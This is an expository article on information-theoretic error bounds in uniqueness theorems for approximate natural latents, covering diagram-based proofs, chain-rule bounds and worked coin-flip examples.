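# Error bounds in uniqueness theorems for approximate natural latents

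## Approximate natural latents and how their errors are measured

A natural latent is a variable that accounts for all the statistical dependence between the parts of a system and that an observer can determine from each part alone. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium: two distant chunks of the gas are independent given the temperature, and measuring either chunk reveals it. John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on the theory of AI alignment, introduced the notion in 2023. They have since published a series of theorems showing that two natural latents over the same system carry nearly the same information. The theorems bound the difference based on how far each variable is from satisfying the defining conditions, but they calculate the bound from these errors in different ways.

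### Two agents with one set of predictions

Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, each build a probabilistic model of the same surroundings. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) assume that both models assign the same probability to every pair of values of two observables, X1 and X2. Each model also contains a latent variable, which the agent does not observe but uses to explain the observables. These latents can differ even though the models make the same predictions. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine famously argued that theories can agree on everything testable and still have quite different internal structures. Alice wants to know when her latent must be a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses.

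Some restriction on Bob is necessary, and Wentworth and Lorell require only that his latent explain the whole interaction between X1 and X2, which means that the two are independent given the latent. Bob could take X1 itself as the latent, since nothing about X1 remains to be learned once it is known, or he could take X2. If Alice's latent is to be a function of Bob's in every case, it must therefore be a function of X1 and also a function of X2. Alice's latent must explain the interaction too, so it must make the observables independent (mediation) and be recoverable from each observable alone (redundancy). Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that a latent meeting both conditions is a function of any latent Bob could choose.

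The earlier post *Natural Latents: The Math* (2023) defines a latent Λ over the observables X = (X1, X2) as a rule P[Λ|X], which gives the probability of each value of Λ for each value of X. An agent can choose only this rule, since the world fixes the distribution of X. For example, if X is a record of rolls of a die and Λ is the die's unknown bias, the rule gives the posterior distribution over the bias for each possible record.

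### Measuring a miss in bits

In practice, variables satisfy the two conditions only approximately, and the theorems express the errors in standard quantities from information theory. The entropy H(Λ) is the average number of bits needed to specify the value of Λ, and the conditional entropy H(Λ|X1) is the average number still needed once X1 is known. The conditional mutual information I(A;B|C) is the average number of bits of information A gives about B when C is already known. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence D(P || Q) is the average of log2(P/Q) over outcomes drawn from P. It measures the average number of extra bits per outcome needed to encode data from P with a code designed for Q.

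One coin flip illustrates all of them. Let X1 and X2 be two written records of the same fair flip. Then H(X1) is 1 bit, H(X1|X2) is 0, and the records share 1 bit of mutual information. Let Q be the distribution for two independent fair flips, which gives each of the four combinations probability 1/4. The true distribution P puts 1/2 on each of the two combinations that can occur, so D(P || Q) = log2(2) = 1 bit. This equals the mutual information because Q is the product of P's marginals. *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets*, another post from 2023, notes that mutual information is the KL divergence from a joint distribution to the product of its marginals.

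A Bayes net is a diagram of arrows between variables. It represents a factorization, which is a product in which each variable depends only on those with arrows into it. People normally use such diagrams to define a distribution, but Wentworth and Lorell take the distribution as given and measure how badly a diagram fits it. This diagram error is the KL divergence from the true distribution to the factorization.

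For mediation the diagram is X1 ← Λ → X2. Its error is

D(P[X1,X2,Λ] || P[Λ] P[X1|Λ] P[X2|Λ]).

The factor P[Λ] cancels inside the logarithm, leaving the average of log2(P[X1,X2|Λ] / (P[X1|Λ] P[X2|Λ])). This average is the conditional mutual information I(X1;X2|Λ), which measures the dependence that remains between the observables given Λ.

Redundancy has a weaker and a stronger version. The weaker version uses the chain X1 → X2 → Λ, which factorizes as P[X1] P[X2|X1] P[Λ|X2]. The true distribution always equals P[X1] P[X2|X1] P[Λ|X1,X2], so dividing it by the factorization leaves only the ratio of P[Λ|X1,X2] to P[Λ|X2]. The error is the average logarithm of this ratio, I(Λ;X1|X2), which is the information X1 adds about the latent once X2 is known. Swapping the observables gives I(Λ;X2|X1). Rerooting the chain, which means drawing its arrows from a different starting variable, leaves the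 error unchanged.

The stronger version uses the diagram Λ ← X1 → Λ, which contains two copies of the same variable. X1 can screen Λ off from itself only if X1 determines Λ. The copies are always equal under the true distribution, but the factorization draws them independently given X1. One factor of P[Λ|X1] therefore remains after cancellation in the ratio of the two distributions, and the error is the average of −log2 P[Λ|X1]. This average is H(Λ|X1), the uncertainty about the latent that remains once X1 is known.

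A latent with small mediation error is a mediator, and one with small redundancy errors is a redund. A stochastic natural latent has small I(X1;X2|Λ), I(Λ;X1|X2) and I(Λ;X2|X1). A deterministic natural latent has small I(X1;X2|Λ), H(Λ|X1) and H(Λ|X2). With more than two observables, redundancy is strong if each observable alone gives the latent, and weak if the observables together still give it when any one of them is left out.

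Every deterministic natural latent is also a stochastic one. X2 cannot remove more uncertainty about Λ than X1 leaves, so I(Λ;X2|X1) is at most H(Λ|X1). But a stochastic natural latent need not be deterministic, as a reader's comment under *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) shows. Suppose a bathroom's temperature (Λ) governs whether the mirror fogs (X1) and whether a person gets goose bumps (X2), and that someone who has seen the mirror learns almost nothing more about the temperature from their skin. Both stochastic redundancy errors can then be small, but H(Λ|X1) is large because the fog does not determine the temperature to the degree.

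### The exact case: a distribution in blocks

When all the errors are zero, the joint distribution of the observables has to take a particular shape. Let each observable consist of two bits, the first common to both and the second a private coin flip. The joint probabilities are these:

| | X2 = 00 | X2 = 01 | X2 = 10 | X2 = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 = 00 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| X1 = 01 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
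| X1 = 10 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| X1 = 11 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

The possible outcomes fall into two blocks that share no row and no column. Either observable alone determines the block, and within a block the observables are independent. The block label, here the common first bit, is therefore an exact natural latent.

*A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem* (Csirmaz, 2023) shows that if both stochastic redundancy errors are zero, Λ must depend on the observables only through the block label. Given X2, X1 adds no information about Λ, so Λ has the same distribution in every possible cell of a column. By the same argument, it has the same distribution in every possible cell of a row. Any two possible cells in a block are connected by moves along rows and columns through possible cells, so Λ has the same distribution throughout the block. *On the Intersection and Composition properties of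 conditional independence* (Boege, 2025) gives this result under its usual name, the double Markov property.

Zero mediation error means that X1 and X2 are independent given Λ. Each observable determines the block label, so if Λ left the label uncertain, X1 and X2 would still be dependent given Λ. Λ must therefore determine the label, and the observables must be independent within each block.

The label is the largest variable that one can compute from either X1 or X2 alone. Its entropy is the common information that Gács and Körner defined in 1973, long before the work on natural latents. As *Distributions Attaining Secret Key at a Rate of the Conditional Mutual Information* (2015) explains, any other function common to the two observables is a function of the label, so the label is unique up to relabelling.

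The exact natural latent in this example depends on the zeros in the table. If every combination of values has positive probability, there is a single block, its label is a constant, and an exact natural latent exists only when X1 and X2 are independent. *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (2015) points out that the common information drops to zero when even a small probability connects the blocks, however distinct they otherwise are. Suppose that with probability 0.001 the outcome is X1 = 01 and X2 = 10, and that otherwise the table holds. Then no exact natural latent exists, but the approximate definitions are meant to cover such cases. The first bit of X1 still has a mediation error of only about 0.001 bits, and an observer of X2 is left with about 0.009 bits of uncertainty about that bit.

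Csirmaz's argument shows that for a fixed distribution without the exact block form, the largest of the three stochastic errors has a positive lower bound that holds for every choice of latent. The theorem does not give the value of this bound.

### What noise does to uniqueness

Appending the outcome of a coin flip to the block label gives another stochastic natural latent over a distribution in blocks. The flip is unrelated to X1 and X2, so they remain independent given the combined variable, and once either observable is known, the other gives no further information about that variable. The table compares this variable with three others over the two-bit example. All errors are in bits, and each pair gives the error for someone who knows X1, then for someone who knows X2.

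| Latent | Mediation error | Stochastic redundancy errors | Deterministic redundancy errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common bit | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Common bit and an unrelated flip | 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Copy of X1 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Constant | 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The extra flip adds nothing to the stochastic errors but counts in full toward the deterministic ones. A June 2024 addendum to *Natural Latents: The Math* illustrates the consequence with 1000 flips of a biased coin. One natural latent might be the bias, another the bias together with a die roll, and a third the bias together with the rainfall in Honolulu on a certain day in 2033. All three contain the same information about the coin flips, but nobody could work out the rainfall from the die roll.

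"Unique" has to mean something different for each kind of latent. Two stochastic natural latents Λ and Λ′ agree in what they imply about the observables X. Each mediates between the other and X, so I(Λ;X|Λ′) and I(Λ′;X|Λ) are both small, and learning Λ when Λ′ is already known would barely change predictions about X. The entropy of one given the other can still be arbitrarily large. Suppose Λ is the common bit plus 100 independent fair coin flips unrelated to X, and Λ′ is the common bit plus 100 different flips. All the stochastic errors are then zero but H(Λ|Λ′) is 100 bits, so the stochastic errors alone cannot bound this entropy.

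Two deterministic natural latents can carry almost no such extra information, and for them uniqueness means that H(Λ|Λ′) and H(Λ′|Λ) are both small, so each latent nearly determines the other. *Approximately Deterministic Natural Latents* (2024) calls this approximate isomorphism, and it gives Alice what she wanted, a translation of her variable itself. The post uses "approximately determined" to mean low conditional entropy. This does imply that some function gets the value right with high probability, although a footnote in the post says it may not. By a standard inequality, the best guess at a variable with h bits of conditional entropy is wrong with probability at most h/2. The converse is false, because a function can be right 99% of the time and still leave 10 bits of entropy if the variable is spread evenly over 2^1000 values in the remaining 1%.

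### Approximate latents for a biased coin

Most examples in this literature are less tidy than blocks with a small leak. Suppose a coin's bias is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and X1 and X2 are equal batches of flips. Given the bias, the batches are independent, so the bias has no mediation error. Its stochastic redundancy error is the information that the second batch adds about the bias once the first is known. For large batches this is almost exactly half a bit, whatever their size, because doubling the data makes the estimate more precise by a factor of √2. The information the batches share keeps growing with their size, however, and is about 3.9 bits for batches of 1000, so an error of half a bit is tolerable by comparison.

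With one flip in each batch, the bias is a much worse approximation to a natural latent. The two flips share only 0.08 bits of information, and the redundancy error of the bias is 0.20 bits. *Natural Latents: The Math* gives two flips of a biased coin as a case where no natural latent exists to a good approximation. A constant has a total error of only 0.08 bits here, but it explains none of the information the flips share. An error in bits therefore means little unless it is compared with the amount of information the variables share.

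The bias is also only a stochastic latent. A batch of flips determines its leading binary digits but not the later ones, so H(Λ|X1) is large. Dropping later digits improves redundancy but worsens mediation. A commenter on *$500 bounty problem*, the 2025 post in which Wentworth and Lorell offered a prize for a proof about this situation, proposed a collection of 32 coins with five-bit labels that encode their biases, each coin tossed 200 times in each batch. The first digit of the label can be read off from either batch with fair confidence, but, as the reply pointed out, the batches are much further from independent given that digit than given the full label.

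The median of a batch of 1000 flips, which is either heads or tails, is an extreme case of the same trade-off. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that someone who has seen the second batch has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first. The median is therefore a very good redund, but it is a poor mediator because the batches still share about 2.9 of their 3.9 bits after conditioning on it.

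### Three senses in which a bound is loose

The uniqueness theorems all bound the gap between two latents by a constant times a sum of errors of the kinds above. Calling such a bound loose can mean quite different things.

One complaint is that no known distribution attains the constant in the error bound. Lorell's *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* (2026) considers replacing a stochastic natural latent with the best deterministic one, which increases the total error by at most some factor C. The discussion under the post lowered the proved value of C to 96, but the worst known distribution requires a factor of only about 1.948. Either there are much worse distributions that haven't been found, or the proof gives a larger C than necessary and a better proof would lower it.

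If some distribution attains the constant in a bound, a better proof cannot lower that constant, even if ordinary distributions fall far below it. Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 theorem bounds the entropy of a redund given a mediator by the mediation error plus the two deterministic redundancy errors. Let X1 and X2 again be two records of one fair flip, with the flip as the redund and a constant as the mediator. Both redundancy errors are zero, the mediation error is 1 bit, and the entropy of the flip given a constant is 1 bit, which equals the bound. For the 1000-flip batches, with the median as redund and the bias as mediator, Wentworth and Lorell get a bound of 0.12 bits by counting the error of 0.058 twice. They leave it as an exercise to show that counting it once is enough, since the first batch gives its own median exactly. The true entropy of the median given the bias is about 0.04 bits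 by a normal approximation. A general bound could get that low only with further assumptions about the distribution.

A bound may also be vacuous, meaning it is no smaller than one that holds without any theorem. The median takes two values, so its entropy given anything is at most 1 bit, and a bound of 1.5 bits on it would be vacuous even if the constant were the best possible. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen, 2026) gives the natural benchmark for replacing stochastic latents with deterministic ones. A constant latent's only error is I(X1;X2), and the only deterministic error of a copy of one observable is the entropy of that observable given the other. Every pair of observables therefore has a deterministic natural latent whose error is the smallest of I(X1;X2), H(X1|X2) and H(X2|X1). For the two single flips, this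 error is 0.08 bits. With C at 96, the theorem would improve on it only for a stochastic latent with a total error below 0.001 bits.

The benchmark can be far too pessimistic. In the two-bit example, all three quantities equal 1 bit, even though the common bit is a deterministic natural latent with zero error.

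## The 2023 theorem: how errors add up through a diagram proof

The oldest of the uniqueness theorems compares a mediator with a redund over the same two observables. It formalizes the idea that whatever either observable alone reveals must already be in any variable that accounts for their dependence. Wentworth and Lorell published it in *Natural Latents: The Math* in December 2023, with a proof that rewrites one diagram into another and adds up the errors along the way. Identifiable steps in the proof make the total larger than necessary.

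### The theorem and its third premise

Let Λ be the mediator, Λ′ the redund, and X the pair (X1, X2). The premises consist of four diagrams, whose errors will be written as follows:

- m = I(X1;X2|Λ), the mediation error of Λ, from X1 ← Λ → X2
- r1 = I(Λ′;X1|X2), a redundancy error of Λ′, from X1 → X2 → Λ′
- r2 = I(Λ′;X2|X1), the other redundancy error, from X2 → X1 → Λ′
- s = I(Λ;Λ′|X), the dependence left between the two latents once X is known, from Λ ← X → Λ′

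The conclusion is that Λ mediates between Λ′ and X. Its diagram is Λ′ ← Λ → X and its error is I(Λ′;X|Λ), the information that Λ′ still gives about the observables when Λ is known. The published bound is

I(Λ′;X|Λ) ≤ 2(m + r + s),

where r is the larger of r1 and r2.

Wentworth and Lorell picture Λ as a pipe between X1 and X2. Anything the observables share has to pass through the pipe, and Λ′ can be learned at either end, so it must pass through too. In the gas example, Λ is the pressure and temperature, and Λ′ records only whether the temperature is above 50°C, so anyone who knows Λ can work out Λ′. This remains true if we add an unrelated die roll to Λ or replace Λ with the complete state of one chunk, because a mediator can contain extra information.

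The pipe picture leaves out the third premise, that s is small. Suppose X1, X2 and Λ are independent fair coin flips, and Λ′ records whether Λ matches X1. The observables are independent given Λ, so m = 0. They reveal nothing about Λ′, separately or together, so r1 and r2 are also 0. But anyone who knows Λ can work out X1 from Λ′, so the conclusion fails by 1 bit. Here s is also 1 bit, because once X1 is known, each latent determines the other.

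### Rules for combining diagrams

The proof uses a small set of rules from *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets*. They all depend on the fact that a diagram's error splits into one term for each variable. List the variables Y1, Y2, ... in an order in which every arrow runs from an earlier variable to a later one. By the chain rule of probability, the true distribution is a product of factors P[Yi | all earlier variables], whereas the diagram keeps only some of the earlier variables, the parents of Yi, in each condition. The error is therefore

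Σi I(Yi; all earlier variables | parents of Yi).

Each term measures what the diagram loses by ignoring the earlier variables that are not parents.

*Rerooting* a chain costs nothing, because P[A]P[B|A] and P[B]P[A|B] are both equal to P[A,B]. Repeating this swap carries the root to any other position.

The *Frankenstein rule* combines two diagrams into a new one. If a single ordering of the variables is consistent with both diagrams, each variable can take its incoming arrows from either one. Each diagram's error is a sum of non-negative terms, one per variable, and every term in the new sum comes from one of the two originals. The new error is therefore at most the sum of the two old errors. *Some Rules* also gives a tighter bound that counts only the terms used, but applying it requires knowing how the original errors divide among the variables.

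By *factorization transfer*, if a second distribution Q fits a diagram exactly and D(P || Q) is at most ε, then P fits the same diagram with an error of at most ε. This holds because, among all distributions with a given factorization, the one built from P's own conditional probabilities is closest to P. Replacing Q's factors with P's subtracts a KL divergence for each variable, so the divergence from P cannot rise.

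*Bookkeeping* covers the routine changes to a single diagram, such as adding an arrow or merging two variables. In October 2024 Wentworth replaced the original list of these changes with one general rule. If every distribution that fits diagram G1 exactly also fits G2 exactly, then the error of G2 is no larger than that of G1. To prove this for a distribution P, let Q be P's factorization along G1. Q fits G2 by assumption, and its divergence from P is the error of G1, so the result follows from factorization transfer.

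One move on the original list was wrong. It allowed any reordering of a group of variables in which every pair has an arrow, as long as this created no loop. In the chain A → B → C, the variables B and C form such a group, and reversing their arrow gives A → B ← C, which requires A and C to be independent. If all three are copies of one fair coin flip, the chain has no error and the altered diagram has an error of 1 bit. Wentworth and Lorell corrected the rule after a reader helped find the mistake. The reordering is safe if no arrow enters the group from outside, and the proof of the 2023 theorem needs it only in that case.

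*Stitching* joins two diagrams that overlap in some variables, if the shared variables screen off the rest of one diagram from the rest of the other. Here the shared variables are the observables, X. The product P[Λ,X]P[Λ′,X]/P[X] has an error of s. Replacing P[Λ,X] with its factorization along the mediation diagram adds m, and replacing P[Λ′,X] with its factorization along a redundancy diagram adds r1 or r2. The surplus factors amount to a KL divergence, which is never negative, so removing them cannot increase the error. The stitched diagram therefore has an error of at most the sum of these three errors.

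### The proof, line by line

The proof begins by stitching the mediation diagram to X1 → X2 → Λ′. The stitched diagram has arrows from Λ to both observables and from X2 to Λ′:

P[Λ] P[X1|Λ] P[X2|Λ] P[Λ′|X2], with error at most m + r1 + s.

The next step adds an arrow from Λ to Λ′. Every pair among Λ, X2 and Λ′ now has an arrow, and none comes in from X1, so bookkeeping allows Λ′ to move to the front:

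P[Λ′] P[Λ|Λ′] P[X2|Λ,Λ′] P[X1|Λ], with error at most m + r1 + s.

A commenter on the 2023 post found the extra arrow suspicious and tried to do without it. The attempt failed because the proof also needs the mirror image of this diagram, and without the arrow no single ordering of the variables suits both. Exchanging the roles of X1 and X2 gives the mirror image:

P[Λ′] P[Λ|Λ′] P[X1|Λ,Λ′] P[X2|Λ], with error at most m + r2 + s.

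The ordering Λ′, Λ, X1, X2 suits both diagrams, so the Frankenstein rule applies. X1 takes its incoming arrow from the diagram in which Λ is its only parent, and X2 does the same in the mirror image. This removes both arrows from Λ′ to the observables, and the two errors add:

P[Λ′] P[Λ|Λ′] P[X1|Λ] P[X2|Λ], with error at most 2m + r1 + r2 + 2s.

Finally, a bookkeeping step merges X1 and X2 into X, giving the chain Λ′ → Λ → X, which rerooting turns into Λ′ ← Λ → X without adding error. Wentworth and Lorell use a single limit for both redundancy errors, and the total becomes 2(m + r + s). The factor of 2 appears because the proof builds one stitched diagram for each observable and counts the errors of all the premises each time.

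### Checking the bound with the chain rule

The quantity in the conclusion is a conditional mutual information, so one can also bound it without diagrams. Suppose first that s = 0. The chain rule for mutual information gives

I(Λ′;X1,X2|Λ) = I(Λ′;X1|Λ) + I(Λ′;X2|Λ,X1).

For the last term, consider what Λ and X2 together add about Λ′ once X1 is known. X2 adds r2, and Λ then adds nothing because s = 0, so the total is r2. Taking Λ first splits the same total into I(Λ′;Λ|X1) and I(Λ′;X2|Λ,X1). Neither part is negative, so

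I(Λ′;X2|Λ,X1) ≤ r2, and likewise I(Λ′;X1|Λ,X2) ≤ r1.

The remaining term, I(Λ′;X1|Λ), cannot exceed the information that Λ′ and X2 together give about X1 when Λ is known. That is m + I(Λ′;X1|Λ,X2), which is at most m + r1. Adding the two pieces,

I(Λ′;X1,X2|Λ) ≤ m + r1 + r2.

When s = 0, the published bound is 2m + 2r, which is too large by m plus the difference between the two redundancy errors. When s is not zero, it enters the argument twice, and the bound becomes m + r1 + r2 + 2s. The published bound from the diagram proof is never more than twice this necessary bound.

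The earlier example of two single flips shows that the smaller bound is tight when s = 0. Let Λ′ be the coin's bias and Λ a constant. Then m is 0.08 bits, and r1 and r2 are 0.20 bits each. The two flips together give 0.48 bits of information about the bias, which is exactly m + r1 + r2, while the published bound is 0.56 bits. Because all three terms are positive here, lowering any one of their coefficients would require raising another. The same derivation solves the exercise about the median of 1000 flips, where only one of the errors is nonzero.

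The bound would be false if the coefficient on s were 1 instead of 2. Let Λ and Λ′ be two independent fair flips, let X1 record whether both came up heads, and let X2 record whether both came up tails. Knowing Λ makes one of the observables constant, so m = 0. The redundancy errors are 0.19 bits each and s is 0.5 bits. Given Λ, the observables determine Λ′, so I(Λ′;X|Λ) is 1 bit. This is more than m + r1 + r2 + s, which is 0.88 bits, but less than m + r1 + r2 + 2s, which is 1.38 bits.

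### Where the slack enters

Each diagram in the proof has an exact error as well as the bound that the rules assign to it. Comparing the two shows how much each step loses. Starting from 2m + r1 + r2 + 2s, the exact errors fall as follows:

| Step | Reduction in the exact error |
|---|---|
| Stitching, in both diagrams | 0 |
| Adding the arrow Λ → Λ′, in both diagrams | I(Λ;Λ′\|X1) + I(Λ;Λ′\|X2) |
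| Frankenstein rule | I(X1;X2\|Λ,Λ′) |
| Merging X1 and X2 | m |

Subtracting these amounts leaves exactly I(Λ′;X|Λ). The diagram proof subtracts none of them, since its rules guarantee only that the error does not rise.

The loss at the Frankenstein step comes from adding error terms that the new diagram doesn't use. In the ordering Λ′, Λ, X1, X2, the diagram that supplies the arrow into X1 has two error terms, I(X1;Λ′|Λ) for X1 and I(X1;X2|Λ,Λ′) for X2. But the new diagram takes the arrow into X2, along with its error term, from the mirror-image diagram, so it doesn't need I(X1;X2|Λ,Λ′). The simple rule includes this term anyway because it adds the whole error of both diagrams, while the tighter version would leave it out.

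Merging the observables loosens the bound by exactly m. Before the merger, the diagram requires X1 and X2 to be independent given Λ, and afterwards it allows any dependence between them. The theorem's conclusion does not involve that independence, but the published bound still includes the error from it. This is why the mediation error appears once in the chain-rule bound and twice in the bound from the diagram proof.

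The commenter who asked about the extra arrow guessed that it was the "lossiest" step apart from the final merger. Whether it is depends on the latents. The arrow added to the first stitched diagram loses I(Λ;Λ′|X2), which is at most r1 + s, and the one in the mirror image loses at most r2 + s. The arrows therefore lose nothing if Λ′ is an exact redund and s = 0. In the example of the median and the bias, the mediation error and the unused Frankenstein term are both zero, so the gap between 0.058 bits and the true value of about 0.04 bits comes entirely from an added arrow.

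The 2023 post also extends the theorem to a third variable Z, which stands for everything else in the world. Z may depend on the observables in any way, as the gas between the two chunks does, but given either observable, it must add almost no information about Λ′. The redundancy errors become I(Λ′;X1,Z|X2) and I(Λ′;X2,Z|X1), and the third premise becomes I(Λ;Λ′|X,Z) = 0. The same chain-rule argument then bounds I(Λ′;X,Z|Λ) by m plus the two new redundancy errors.

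### Securing the third premise by resampling

The third premise relates two latents that may belong to different agents. Alice's model gives the probabilities of her latent for each value of X, and Bob's model does the same for his. Neither model contains both latents, so nothing fixes their joint distribution. When a reader raised this, Wentworth replied that it was unclear what such a distribution would mean and asked whose it would be. It could belong to an agent reasoning about both latents at once, for example to find out whether the other agent's concept matches its own. Wentworth called this treatment "still a bit fishy conceptually".

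Resampling solves the mathematical problem. Given X, one draws a new Λ from P[Λ|X], using new randomness independent of Λ′. This makes s exactly zero. The new Λ has the same joint distribution with X as the old one, so its mediation and redundancy errors are unchanged. Only one latent needs to be redrawn, and redrawing Λ′ instead works equally well. In the matching coins example, X gives no information about Λ′, so the redrawn Λ′ is another fair flip. Someone who knows Λ can no longer work out X1 from the new Λ′, and the conclusion holds exactly.

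The drawback is that the theorem now describes the redrawn latent, not the original. For the gas, the redrawn latent is a pressure and temperature drawn from the range consistent with the two chunks, regardless of what a thermometer elsewhere in the container might show. This makes no difference to predictions about the two chunks, but redrawing removes any connection between Alice's original latent and Bob's that doesn't pass through X.

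Wentworth and Lorell warn that removing the randomness by replacing the latent with a best estimate computed from X can destroy a natural latent, and that the subtlest mistakes in using the theory tend to arise here. With the two batches of 1000 flips, a redraw of the bias given all 2000 flips has the same small errors as the bias itself. The observed frequency of heads over both batches is very close to such a redraw, but anyone who knows the frequency and the first batch can calculate exactly how many heads the second batch contains. By a normal approximation, the frequency's redundancy errors are about 6 bits each and its mediation error is about 5 bits. Its last digits carry a lot of information about the flips, which the noise in the redraw removes.

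In March 2025 Wentworth and Lorell restated the theorem in a paper for the proceedings of ILIAD, a conference on AI alignment. They called the theorem "Mediator Bottlenecks Redund" and named its third premise "independent latents". The March paper has the same title as the September 2025 paper on deterministic latents, but it still concerns stochastic ones, and its worked example uses the same bound of 2(m + r + s). It adds the setting of Alice and Bob. Bob can bring Alice's latent into his own model by adopting her rule for drawing it from X. If he uses fresh randomness, the two latents are independent given X and the theorem applies.

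Alice's guarantee is then that her latent is a *stochastic function* of Bob's, meaning that once Bob's latent is known, X gives no further information about hers. As before, she can guarantee this for every mediator only if her latent is natural, because Bob could use X1 or X2 alone as his latent. The error would then be one of her own redundancy errors, I(Λ;X2|X1) if he uses X1 or I(Λ;X1|X2) if he uses X2. Any bound that holds for all of Bob's choices must therefore be at least as large as her larger redundancy error.

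When Wentworth and Lorell presented the successor to the March paper, they called the earlier paper "mediocre" and blamed its stochastic latents, which had put an "ugly and confusing caveat" on everything in it. Alice's guarantee covers only what her latent implies about X, and she may have to replace the latent with a redraw to get that guarantee.

### From the same predictions to the same variable

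The June 2024 addendum to *Natural Latents: The Math* strengthens the conclusion for latents that contain little noise. If Λ and Λ′ are both natural latents over X, applying the theorem in both directions shows that each mediates between the other and X. The addendum then assumes that X nearly determines each latent, meaning that H(Λ|X) and H(Λ′|X) are small. The diagram for this assumption is Λ ← X → Λ, and likewise for Λ′. The assumption is weaker than deterministic redundancy because both observables can be used together to determine the latent.

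The addendum combines these diagrams with those from the theorem and concludes that each latent nearly determines the other. The chain rule for entropy shows how the errors enter:

H(Λ′|Λ) = I(Λ′;X|Λ) + H(Λ′|X,Λ) ≤ I(Λ′;X|Λ) + H(Λ′|X).

Once Λ is known, the remaining uncertainty about Λ′ consists of a part that X would resolve, which the theorem bounds, and a part that would remain even if X were also known. If s = 0, the total is at most m + r1 + r2 + H(Λ′|X). Using the published bound instead of the chain-rule bound gives 2(m + r) + H(Λ′|X). To bound H(Λ′|Λ), it is enough that X nearly determines Λ′. Λ may contain any amount of noise, because the matching condition, that X nearly determines Λ, is needed only to bound H(Λ|Λ′).

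Latents of this kind also make resampling unnecessary. The dependence s between Λ and Λ′ given X is at most H(Λ′|X), the uncertainty about Λ′ given X. Keeping s in the calculation gives a bound of m + r1 + r2 + s + H(Λ′|X), so the third premise adds at most one more H(Λ′|X). The March 2025 paper also notes that a latent with low entropy given X satisfies the third premise closely enough.

The extra term can be large. Unrelated noise in Λ′ necessarily adds its full entropy to the bound, and for a coin's exact bias the term is infinite. Translating the variable itself then requires rounding the bias first, which adds some mediation error.

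For the two batches of 1000 flips, suppose Alice rounds the bias by dividing the range from 0 to 1 into ten equal intervals. By a normal approximation, the 2000 flips leave only about 0.2 bits of uncertainty about the interval, out of 3.3 bits in all. But given the interval, the batches still share about 1 bit of information. Bob could divide the range at 0.05, 0.15 and so on instead, and his latent would have similar errors. Each of Alice's intervals then contains equal parts of two of Bob's, so knowing her latent leaves exactly 1 bit of uncertainty about his. The chain-rule bound comes to about 1.4 bits. The two latents share most of their information, but no proof could lower the bound below 1 bit in this example.

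In July 2024, a month after the addendum, *Approximately Deterministic Natural Latents* gave a much shorter proof of the same result, which starts from deterministic redundancy instead of adding determinism at the end.

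## The 2025 theorem for deterministic latents: a bound of three error terms

In *Approximately Deterministic Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell assumed that each observable nearly determines the redund, which they found made the mathematics "a lot shorter and simpler". The result, "Mediator Determines Redund", became the central theorem of their September 2025 paper. It bounds the entropy of the redund given the mediator by a sum of three errors, and a small construction shows that no formula in those three errors can give a tighter bound.

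### The statement

Let Λ again be the mediator and Λ′ the redund. The theorem uses three errors:

- m = I(X1;X2|Λ), the mediation error of Λ
- d1 = H(Λ′|X1), the uncertainty about Λ′ that X1 leaves
- d2 = H(Λ′|X2), the uncertainty about Λ′ that X2 leaves

The conclusion is

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ m + d1 + d2.

Wentworth and Lorell use a single limit d for both redundancy errors, so the published bound is m + 2d. One of their examples of a redund is the colour of a bicycle in a photograph, which any small patch of the bicycle's frame reveals. A variable that explains everything the patches have in common must include the colour, because otherwise the patches would still predict each other's colour. The theorem bounds the error in this conclusion when the patches reveal the colour imperfectly or the variable leaves some dependence between them unexplained.

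Unlike the 2023 theorem, the new theorem does not require the two latents to be almost independent given X. Each of its three errors involves the observables and only one of the latents, so Alice and Bob can each calculate their own errors from their own models. The bound then holds for every joint distribution of the two latents that is consistent with both models.

The new bound holds in the matching-coins example, where Λ′ records whether Λ matches X1. All the stochastic errors are zero, but neither observable alone gives any information about Λ′, so d1 and d2 are 1 bit each. The bound is 2 bits, and the true value of H(Λ′|Λ) is 1 bit. The deterministic errors automatically limit the dependence between the latents, since I(Λ;Λ′|X) is at most H(Λ′|X), which is no larger than either d1 or d2.

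The stricter premise also means the theorem applies to fewer cases. For the exact bias of a coin, d1 and d2 are both infinite, so the theorem gives no finite bound until someone rounds the bias. Noise in the mediator still does not increase the bound.

### The Dangly Bit Lemma

The diagram proof relies on one new rule. If X nearly determines Y, then Y can depend only slightly on anything else once X is fixed. One can therefore add a copy of Y to any diagram that contains X, with a single arrow from X to the copy, and the diagram will fit almost as well as before. Wentworth and Lorell call the copy a "dangly bit".

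Suppose a diagram over X and some other variables Z has error e. The Dangly Bit Lemma states that the diagram with the extra copy of Y has an error of at most e + H(Y|X). To prove it, let Q[X,Z] be the factorization along the old diagram. The new diagram then corresponds to Q[X,Z] P[Y|X], and the divergence of the true distribution from this product splits into two terms:

D(P[X,Y,Z] || Q[X,Z] P[Y|X]) = D(P[X,Z] || Q[X,Z]) + I(Y;Z|X).

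The first term is the old error e. The second is the information that Z adds about Y given X, which is at most H(Y|X), the uncertainty about Y given X. The second term equals H(Y|X) when Z includes other copies of Y, as the lemma allows, because Z then reveals Y completely.

The 2024 post illustrates the lemma with the smallest possible diagram, X → Z, which fits every distribution exactly because P[X,Z] = P[X] P[Z|X]. Adding a copy of Y gives Y ← X → Z, whose error is I(Y;Z|X). By the lemma, this error is at most H(Y|X).

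The theorem follows from using the lemma twice:

1. Start with the mediation diagram, X1 ← Λ → X2. Its error is m.
2. Add a copy of Λ′ below X1, which gives Λ′ ← X1 ← Λ → X2. The error is now at most m + d1.
3. Add another copy of Λ′ below X2, which gives Λ′ ← X1 ← Λ → X2 → Λ′. The error is now at most m + d1 + d2.
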